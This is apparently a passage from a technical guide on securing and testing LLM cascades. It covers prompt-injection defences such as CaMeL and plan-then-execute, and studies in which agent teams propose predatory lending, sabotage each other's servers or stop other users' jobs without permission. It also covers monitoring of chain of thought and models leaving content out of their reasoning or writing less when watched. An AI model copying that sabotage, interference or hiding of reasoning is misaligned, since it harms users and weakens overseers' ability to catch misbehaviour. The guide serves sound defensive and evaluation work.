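The simplest restriction is to give each step only the tools and data it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. A step that summarises an email needs no tools, and if the program never passes it `send_email`, no wording in the email can make it send one. However, an injection can still misuse any tools that a step does have. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can only find and move files, but an injection could still make it move sensitive files to a public network drive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about sandboxes, which confine a program to certain resources. If the sandbox permits email, injected text can still cause the program to send out private data in a plausible message.

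Least privilege adds little overhead at run time, but someone has to decide what each step needs, and a step with too few tools will fail on unusual cases. Products often do what is easier and let every agent inherit the main session's permissions, as PromptArmor found with Claude Code's workflows.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the extreme version an action selector. The model picks an action, such as "send a link to the customer's last order", from a fixed list and never sees the result. Text in the result therefore can't affect the model, but the model also can't use the result to decide what to do next.

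### Returning typed values

A cascade usually has to read outside text. It can give that job to a model with no tools and accept only replies of a fixed type, such as a number, a date or one option from a list. Ordinary code rejects any other reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate call reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but its author could have achieved that by sending an invoice, and the file can't affect how the assistant treats other files.

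The letter-counting program works the same way if it stops on any reply other than "yes" or "no". A hostile letter can then only spoil its own entry in the count or halt the program. But the root model printed a few of the letters before it wrote the code, so a hostile letter in that sample could still influence that code.

Many tasks need free text, such as a summary. For these, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Its output goes into a variable. A privileged model plans the work and requests the tools, referring to the variable by name without seeing its contents. Ordinary code inserts the contents when a tool runs.

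This keeps instructions in outside text from reaching the planner, but an attacker may still control the contents of the variable. The quarantined model can also leak any secret in its prompt through its output, so it should receive only the text it has to process. Because the planner can't see the variable's contents, it can't adjust its plan when they are unexpected.

### Fixing the plan before reading

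If the program chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside text, that text can't add a call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) is a guide to building such systems, called plan-then-execute.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. An injection hidden in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or start a search of the mailbox, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can rewrite the body of the email. The boss might then receive a convincing request that appears to come from a trusted employee.

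This defence makes agents less flexible. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer decide to run a second query after seeing the results of the first. Recursive language models can't use the strict form of this defence because the root model plans as it reads.

### CaMeL and the origin of values

A fixed plan protects the choice of tools but leaves their arguments exposed. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds protection for the arguments. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

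1. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It calls a quarantined model whenever the plan needs information from outside text.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

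For example, a policy may allow a password change only if the new password came from the user. If the policies are right and the interpreter has no bugs, injected text can't change the plan or get a value into a call where the policies forbid it. It can still falsify a value that the policies permit.

The labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a meeting time. Anyone in the channel could have posted a false address, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message, even if Bob posted the address himself.

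Such blocks are common. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use office, chat, banking and travel tools. There were no attacks, so the blocks prevented no harm. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, including 28 of the 40 office tasks but only 6 of the 21 chat tasks. In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and policies stopped most or all of the remaining 26. A stronger planner should reduce the 22 failures, but its plans would still have to satisfy the policies. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks Haiku would have completed without CaMeL.

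CaMeL checks each tool call separately, which makes it hard to express rules about a whole run, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT, an extension, converts the plan into a diagram of its possible runs and checks them against these rules before any tool starts. If a run would break a rule, the planner receives that run as feedback and tries again.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* had argued that features of Python such as dynamic typing make this kind of advance check difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty because CaMeL's plans use so little of Python. They could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. The other six depend at least partly on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a file at that moment. CaMeLoT also assumes that any loop might stop after any number of rounds, so it may reject some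 safe plans.

### Keeping permission out of the model's hands

Many cascades have a second model approve each action, but that model also reads text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the approving model fails completely.

The pipeline has a Supervisor that passes tasks along, a Researcher that retrieves information, a Validator that approves or rejects the action, and an Executor that carries it out on a database of 1,000 email headers. The Researcher and the Validator ran on the same open model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. The pipeline ran each of 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times.

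In the first attack, a routine that forged approvals replaced the Validator. Without further protection, every unsafe action went through. Safin and colleagues then had the Executor require a signed, single-use token and check each action against a separate policy. The forging routine still approved everything, but no unsafe action went through in any trial, and all the safe tasks still went through.

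They also tested the two protections separately, with one run per condition, against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign forged approvals.

The zero unsafe actions in the main experiment are less impressive than they sound, because the policy used the same labels that graded the trials, so any correct implementation would have scored zero. Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a hand-written list of permitted actions and data, and again no unsafe action went through. But they wrote both the list and the tasks, and the two matched in all 60 cases. A real list will have gaps. It also doesn't record whether the user wanted a particular action, so an injected request for something on the list would pass. The experiment is good evidence that a compromised checker need not lead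 to harm, but it doesn't show how hard it is to write the list.

The second attack put a fake approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. It caused no unsafe actions, even without the protections, because it made the Validator more likely to reject tasks. But the Validator also rejected 59% of the safe tasks without the protections and 49% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. An attacker could therefore still use this method to disrupt the work.

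These rejections fell from 49% to 7% when an added call removed fake approvals before they reached the Validator. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped those. The fake approvals were easy to spot, and Safin and colleagues warn that subtler ones might get past both models.

A program can also require a person to approve actions, which handles cases that no list anticipates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for sensitive actions but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. Approval works best when requests are rare and show exactly what the program is about to do.

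### The meeting assistant with separated roles

The assistant that schedules Dana's meeting can combine all of these defences in a short program:

```python
def schedule_from_email(message_id, guest):
    email = read_email(message_id)
    reply = quarantined_call(
        "Give the date, start time and length in minutes of the "
        "meeting that this email proposes. " + email)
    slot = parse_slot(reply)       # a date, a time and a whole number
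    if not allowed("create_event", guest, slot):
        raise PermissionError("Ask the user")
    create_event("Meeting", guest, slot)
```

The program uses the user's request to determine the message and the guest before any model reads the email. Dana's address comes from the user's address book, because an attacker can fake the sender's address on an email. `parse_slot` stops the program unless the reply is a date, a time and a number. `allowed` is ordinary code that accepts only guests from the address book and meetings of up to two hours, in working hours, within the next 60 days.

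| What text in the email could cause | Single agent with four tools | Separated roles |
|---|---|---|
| A search of other emails | Yes | No, the program never runs a search |
| An email to somebody else | Yes | No, the program has no step that sends one |
| An invitation to a stranger | Yes | No, the guest is fixed in advance |
| The attacker's own words in the calendar | Yes | No, the title is always "Meeting" |
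| A meeting at the wrong time | Yes | Yes, within the limits in `allowed` |

The quarantined model may be as easy to fool as the single agent was, but if fooled, it can now only give a wrong time or cause an error. Dana could have caused the wrong time by proposing a false one.

The title is fixed because copying it from the email would reopen a path for injections. The attacker's text would stay in the calendar, and an assistant would read it when the user asked it to send someone the day's schedule.

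The program is also less useful than the single agent. If Dana writes "Tuesday or Wednesday, whichever suits Priya", the program can't check Priya's calendar, and a date parser will probably reject the reply. The builder can write another function for common cases like this and send the rest to the user.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect email assistants to lose little usefulness, because outside text should rarely determine which actions to take. But in one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender requests. The email then has to determine what the assistant looks up, and a malicious sender can ask for something confidential, so someone has to read the reply before it is sent. Even a careful reader could miss data encoded in invisible characters, so the program should remove those characters before the review.

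## Testing the safety of the whole system

The defences in the meeting program limit what a stranger's text can make it do. But a cascade can also cause harm when nobody attacks it, even if every model in it has passed its developer's safety tests.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A safety test usually gives a model a complete request and records whether the model refuses or does something harmful. In a cascade, most calls receive only part of the job. Suppose a bank asks a cascade to increase its profit from loans. One call identifies the customers who pay the highest interest, a second finds the postcodes where such customers live, and a third drafts a letter offering them a loan that renews itself. A model that would refuse to plan predatory lending might well do any of these tasks, because each is ordinary office work on its own and no single call receives the combination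 that makes them harmful.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson makes the general point that a group of agents may lack a safety property that all its members have, and may have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone. Developers rarely test for either. Anderson found only two exceptions in system cards, the documents in which developers publish a model's test results: some basic tests of what groups of Claude Opus 5 agents can do, and a simulation in which agents compete to make money.

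Behavior that is harmless in one agent can also cause problems when many agents do it. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Retrying a failed request is sensible for one agent, so a test with one agent would probably have missed the problem.

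### Single agents and teams on the same tasks

Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of individually safe models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody is trying to get around the safeguards. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

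Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs, modelled on cases where a US agency had taken action against a company. The other two were software jobs. One involved a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and the second involved a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs low.

Each result got a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. The software's scores came from running the finished program, for example by counting missed sepsis cases. For the consulting jobs, a model graded the proposals, using an ethics rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The consulting teams worked by email, with roles such as research director or cost analyst. The single agent was given the same list of roles and told to simulate their discussion, to make the comparison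 fairer.

One job was to help a regional bank earn more from consumer loans. According to the summary in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

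The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams got better business results and scored lower on ethics in all three settings. With the newer model, the gap nearly closed in two settings but stayed the same for the news recommender. A builder who checked only the consulting jobs would have concluded that the upgrade solved the problem.

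Refusals explain part of the gap, since a refusal gets a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. On the original seven-point scale, the ethics gap for Opus 4.1 was 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical, with average scores of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. The grading model's scores were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger difference.

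Judging from the logs, there seem to be two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did those jobs without considering the purpose of the proposal. When an agent did raise an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Review didn't reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

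Claude Sonnet 4 had a similarly large gap, but the two GPT models in the study had none overall. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its teams barely functioned. All of these models are now old. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often a team would do harm in ordinary work.

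### Nobody responsible for the result

Four of the same researchers then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The study ran the two software tasks and ten consulting tasks with five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. The software team had a project manager, who split up the work, and eight programmers.

In the sepsis task, for example, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents are asked for a program that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program has to catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents can't meet both goals and have to decide which one matters more. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program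 catches.

Teams of Mythos Preview agents scored 59 percentage points below a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a small gap on one task doesn't mean that a model's teams will be safe on another, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap.

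Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people failing to act because each assumes someone else will. They had a model read the logs of every sepsis run and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that it harmed patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After adjusting for all three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

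Most of that reduction came from the last behaviour. A gap of 17 points remained after adjusting for testing and noticing alone, which suggests that the teams' main problem was failing to act on what they found. An agent that sees a fault in someone else's module but works only on its own is following its instructions, and in many settings that is what the user wants.

This evidence is only correlational. The model that read the logs also had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

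The experiments with changes to the team are more useful to a builder, because they test the remedies directly. Several obvious ones were unreliable:

- A group chat for all nine agents partly helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall.
- Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were other programmers, dedicated reviewers or the manager. Instructions to look for safety problems didn't change that.
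- Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't work reliably either.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. The most reliable remedy combined a lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work and shared with everyone. With this combination, every model's teams returned to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of that level, except for Opus 4.6's teams, which stayed 8 points behind. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

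The specification alone raised sepsis scores by about 15 points, but it did not make agents more likely to test the program or notice harm. It seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. A builder who publishes a specification therefore still needs to assign someone to check the finished system.

All five models were Claude models, so nobody knows yet whether a safety lead would help other models as much. The experiments also use a single agent's behaviour as the target. That target makes sense for a model that behaves well alone, but it would be a poor one for GPT-4.1 in the earlier study.

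### Agents that share a resource

The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. A different problem arises when each person has their own agent and the agents compete for something. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each agent served one user and could message the others. They used 77 scenarios in four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

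| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Group orders and bookings | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | – |

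Each setting needed a different remedy. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value was enough for the team to beat the single agent with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. In the clinic, the agents tended to offer urgent patients a later date or an alternative instead of moving a routine appointment. Stricter booking instructions raised the team's score to 95.3%, above the single agent's.

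For group orders, a lead made almost no difference. Orders failed because agents checked out before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders without changes, 45.5% honoured the request, compared with 73.1% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages.

Two of the findings matter for test design. In the group orders, another agent had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the request was in that agent's prompt at checkout in only 47% to 67%. Checking only the sent messages would have missed this problem. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a test that measured only the group's total score would have rewarded it.

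Agents with incompatible goals can also become hostile. Anthropic had three agents translate the same program on the same server, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that kept stopping the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A test with one agent would have measured only how well it translated the program.

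### Several causes behind one number

Moving from one model to a cascade changes many things at once, so these results don't show that splitting up work by itself makes models less safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated some of these changes in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, using a simple cascade where a planner writes the steps and an executor carries them out.

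They wrote 30 synthetic harmful requests in two versions, one plain and one reworded as routine work. For example, an order to delete a live table of users became an order to remove an outdated table. The executor then received each request in five ways:

1. The plain request, with no planner.
2. The reworded request, with no planner.
3. The planner's output for the reworded request, as an ordinary message.
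4. The planner's output for the plain request, with a statement that the planner had approved the task.
5. The planner's output for the reworded request, with the same statement.

Comparing the second condition with the first measures the effect of the wording. Comparing the third with the second measures the effect of the planner, and comparing the fifth with the third measures the effect of the statement of approval.

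Liu and colleagues conclude that the difference between a direct call and a cascade mixes these effects and is not a stable property of the architecture. The effects can cancel out. If rewording makes the executor more willing to do harm but the planner refuses more often, the overall result may not change, and the test would miss a problem that appears when the builder replaces the planner. The effects also depend on which models fill the two roles, so Liu and colleagues recommend testing the exact pair the builder plans to use.

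This fits the earlier results better than a general rule that teams are unsafe does. Shen and colleagues found a gap that varied by model and task, and the gap that Srinivasan and colleagues studied mostly disappeared when one agent was responsible for the result.

### Safe changes that fail together

A cascade that passes its tests can become unsafe later because builders keep changing its prompts, memory and tools. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that lets members of an authorised group use any bank account stored in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the memory. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

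To look for such failures in practice, they let existing methods update the memory, prompts, skills and tools of an agent running on Qwen3-32B. None of the updates was designed to do harm. For each pair of updates to different components, they ran the agent four times: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs in which the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with either update alone. They also checked the logs for evidence that the violation needed both updates, which helps rule out chance failures.

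On the three benchmarks, 22 of 157, 2 of 11, and 19 of 1,243 pairs of updates failed. The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together, even though each update and each pair was safe. These failures show that approving each change separately isn't enough. The failure rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the pairs, so they don't predict how often such failures will occur in a product.

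Testing every combination quickly becomes too expensive. With three components and $n$ items in each, the number of combinations across components is

$$3n^2+n^3$$

With ten items in each component, there are 1,300 combinations, and adding one more item creates another 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that maps which items are likely to interact and checks an action only when such items appear together in a run. The monitor checked between 20% and 34% of actions and let through 3 of the 43 two-way failures, compared with one when every action was checked.

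### A test plan

1. **Give the same tasks to a single model and to the cascade.** Include some in which the cascade's goal conflicts with somebody's safety, since these produced the gaps in the studies above. Decide in advance how much harm is acceptable, because the single model may be unsafe too.
2. **Change one thing at a time.** If the cascade does worse, put the parts back separately: the wording of the sub-tasks, the planner, the roles, the statement that someone has approved the work. Use the models that will run in the final product.
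3. **Test pairs of changes that share data or permissions.** Run the cascade with neither change, with each alone and with both. If $f_{00}$, $f_{10}$, $f_{01}$ and $f_{11}$ are the rates of harmful results, the part that comes from the combination is

$$f_{11}-f_{10}-f_{01}+f_{00}$$

   With rates of 1%, 1%, 2% and 9%, this is 7 percentage points, although each change looked nearly harmless alone.

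4. **Score the final outcome as well as each step.** Every module of the sepsis program could pass its own tests while the whole program sent sick patients home. A good final result can also hide harm along the way, such as cancelled jobs that belonged to other users. For messages between agents, check what was in the receiving agent's prompt, not only what another agent sent.
5. **Run enough tests.** If none of 300 independent runs causes harm, the true rate could still be about 1%. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 2% from one of 6%, the builder needs roughly 370 runs of each version. Repeating one scenario many times counts for less than using many scenarios.
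6. **Test again after any part changes.** This includes a new model version, an edited prompt, a new tool and anything the cascade has added to its own memory. Keep a fixed set of tasks for this, and add every failure found in use.

The single agent and the cascade should also have comparable tools and budgets. Otherwise, the cascade may cause more harm simply because it has better tools or a larger budget.

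### What official guidance asks for

In August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute wrote for the department. It presents a selection of possible controls from which each organisation can choose according to the risk. It is not a regulation, and the government does not commit itself to the report's conclusions.

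Their central advice is "to test the system, not its components". This means running all the agents together in a controlled environment, set up as they will be in use, and letting them interact for many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. They suggest starting with a few agents and a small set of permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. The final output should also be checked against the user's original request, because it can fail to meet that request even when each agent has done its own part correctly.

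Another recommended test is to introduce faults on purpose where agents hand over work. A tester can make an agent unavailable, corrupt an intermediate result, delay a reply or have two tools contradict each other, and then see whether the system limits the fault's effects or makes them worse.

In a public experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent looking for the list created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A tester could plant a false file like this before launch.

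Reid and colleagues treat evaluation as an unsolved problem. It is hard to decide where the system ends, agents adapt to each other during a run, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Evaluation also uses many tokens. Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish 74 scenarios, and running each one once with Opus 5 agents that can message each other takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Running each one 20 times, as they usually do, would take about 68 billion.

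The builder may not control every agent in the system. A company can test its customer-service cascade thoroughly with simulated people, but some customers now send their own agents, which the company has never tested and can't change. Reid and colleagues warn that the combined system may fail in ways that the company's own agents never would among themselves.

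## Reading and supervising the intermediate steps

Tests before launch can't cover every situation that will come up in use, so someone also has to monitor a cascade while it runs. Cascades make this easier because the work passes between calls as text, which a person can read, check and correct before the next call uses it.

### Supervising the process as well as the result

This argument goes back to Ought's work on factored cognition, which means splitting a hard problem into small, mostly independent pieces. A person may be able to judge every piece even when nobody can judge the final answer.

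Reppert and colleagues at Ought give two reasons to supervise steps as well as results. First, some results are hard to evaluate. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast for ten years, so a model trained on people's ratings may learn to write forecasts that only look systematic. Second, training on results may teach a model to mislead its evaluators by exploiting gaps in the scoring.

Dohan and colleagues discuss safety only briefly. They cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, and describe it as a proposal to make a system's hidden variables explicit so that advanced AI is safer and easier to interpret. A cascade makes explicit the variables that its programmer names, but naming a variable `thought` doesn't ensure that it contains the model's actual reasons.

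### Finding the step that fails

Reppert and colleagues tried this kind of supervision with a method they call iterated decomposition. A developer starts with as few steps as possible, runs the program on cases with known answers, looks for the step that caused each failure, and improves or splits that step.

A program to identify the placebo in a clinical trial might find the most relevant section of the paper and then ask what the placebo was. If the answer is wrong, the developer can see whether the program picked the wrong section or misread the right one. One possible fix is to have the program list the paper's experiments first and ask about each separately.

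This method produced their large gains in the tests on placebos and language-processing papers. It also raised accuracy from 53% to 70% in judging whether participants kept to their treatment. All three tests used papers held back from development, and the baselines were programs that split the task less.

The supervisor was always the program's developer, who had the right answers. The study is therefore good evidence that supervising the steps helps with debugging, but the safety argument is about questions whose answers nobody knows, where a supervisor would have to judge each step on its own merits. Reppert and colleagues say that splitting up the work helped mostly by making better use of long documents. Current models handle long documents much better, so supervision may now be the only reason to split up the work.

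Reading the parts seems to help people judge a model's answers. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xie and colleagues, in which people were better at telling when a model was right if they could ask it sub-questions. They also cite Press and colleagues, who found in 2022 that models gave the wrong answer to about 40% of the compound questions for which they could answer every part. A supervisor who approves each part therefore still has to read the step that combines them.

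### Between calls and within a call

If two calls share no memory, the second can use the first's work only through the text in its prompt, so anyone who reads that text sees everything that passed between them. Within a single call, a model may write out its reasoning before it answers, but the answer doesn't have to depend on that reasoning. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

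Selection-Inference withholds the question from the inference call, which draws the conclusion. When that call concludes that Greg the lion is white, a reader knows exactly which facts it received. The selection call does receive the question, so it may have predicted the answer first and picked facts to support it. A supervisor can check the conclusion against the selected facts, but to check the selection they have to search the full list for omitted facts, such as a statement that Greg is unusually dark.

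The calls can also be less separate than they appear in the program. Both usually run on the same model, so the second can draw on everything the model learned in training. If the trial is famous, it might name the placebo from memory and ignore the passage in its prompt. Information could also pass between the calls through a shared file, or through reasoning that a provider carries over from one call to the next.

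If a person edits the text passed to the next call, that call receives only the edited version. But editing the reasoning within a call may not change the answer, because the answer may not depend on that reasoning.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of splitting a question into sub-questions. They cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted mistakes into it, and measured how often the final answer changed. By these measures, the reasoning was most faithful when separate calls answered the sub-questions, though accuracy was lower than with ordinary chain of thought. This fits the rationale for Selection-Inference, but the effect may well differ in size for current models, which can do far more within each call.

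### Too much to read, and messages that mislead

A run with 1,000 calls of 300 words each produces 300,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 20 hours to read them all, so nobody will read every run in full.

Builders therefore use models to read the intermediate steps. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor could catch far more cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning than by reading only its actions and outputs. The monitor could be weaker than the model it watched. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports the same advantage in a broader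 set of tests, and finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

Long logs are hard for people to read, though the extra length often helps automated readers. A model can summarise the log for a person, but the summary may omit a crucial sentence, so it should link every claim to the original text.

A short message can also mislead a reader. Suppose a planner sends the next call the instruction "apply the usual exclusions", and that call removes every patient over 65 from an analysis. The instruction looks routine, and a reader can't tell which exclusions "usual" covers. This can happen without any intent to hide the exclusions, because two copies of one model share habits of interpretation that a person doesn't have. Requiring the planner to list the exclusions would make the decision visible.

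### Reasoning that models don't write down

The safety argument is weaker if a model can do a large part of the job without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, though the uncertainty interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days.

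A newer model goes much further, at least in maths. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December results, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. The two studies used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but an increase from 6 minutes to 40 is almost three doublings.

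Whatever makes models better generally also seems to improve their unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong link between unwritten reasoning and text prediction, and notes press reports that Astra has a looped design, which lets a model run the same layers several times before it writes the next token.

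These tests measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and don't show that models are hiding anything. Ward and colleagues point out that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. They consider their figures a lower bound, because forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may make it perform worse.

This result affects how large a cascade's steps can be. Suppose a program splits an analysis into maths problems that would each take a person half an hour. With a model like Astra, the text between calls might contain only answers, leaving the supervisor no working to read. Smaller steps would show more of the work but require more calls. The alternative is to choose steps whose answers a person or a program can check without seeing the reasoning.

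Splitting a task into separate calls still limits hidden reasoning in a way that a single long call doesn't. When a call ends, anything the model worked out but didn't write down is lost, and the next call has to start from the text. That call may work out the same thing again, but a plan that takes hours of thought can't build up unseen over many calls unless each one can reconstruct it from the text it receives.

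Monitoring also remains strongest for long reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models may have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks, even though what they write is an incomplete record. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

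### Control over what goes into the reasoning

A model may also be able to choose what its written reasoning contains. In UK AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

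Builders give such instructions without thinking about monitoring. A prompt that asks for brief reasoning, or tells the model not to mention a client's finances in its notes, also removes evidence from the log. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored, as 凤凰网 also reports. It therefore makes sense to search a cascade's prompts for such instructions and compare runs with and without them.

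The effect of training on this ability is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could improve their control. The kind of training probably matters, and so does the model. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A builder who plans to rely on written reasoning should look for results on the exact model.

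### Scoring the written reasoning

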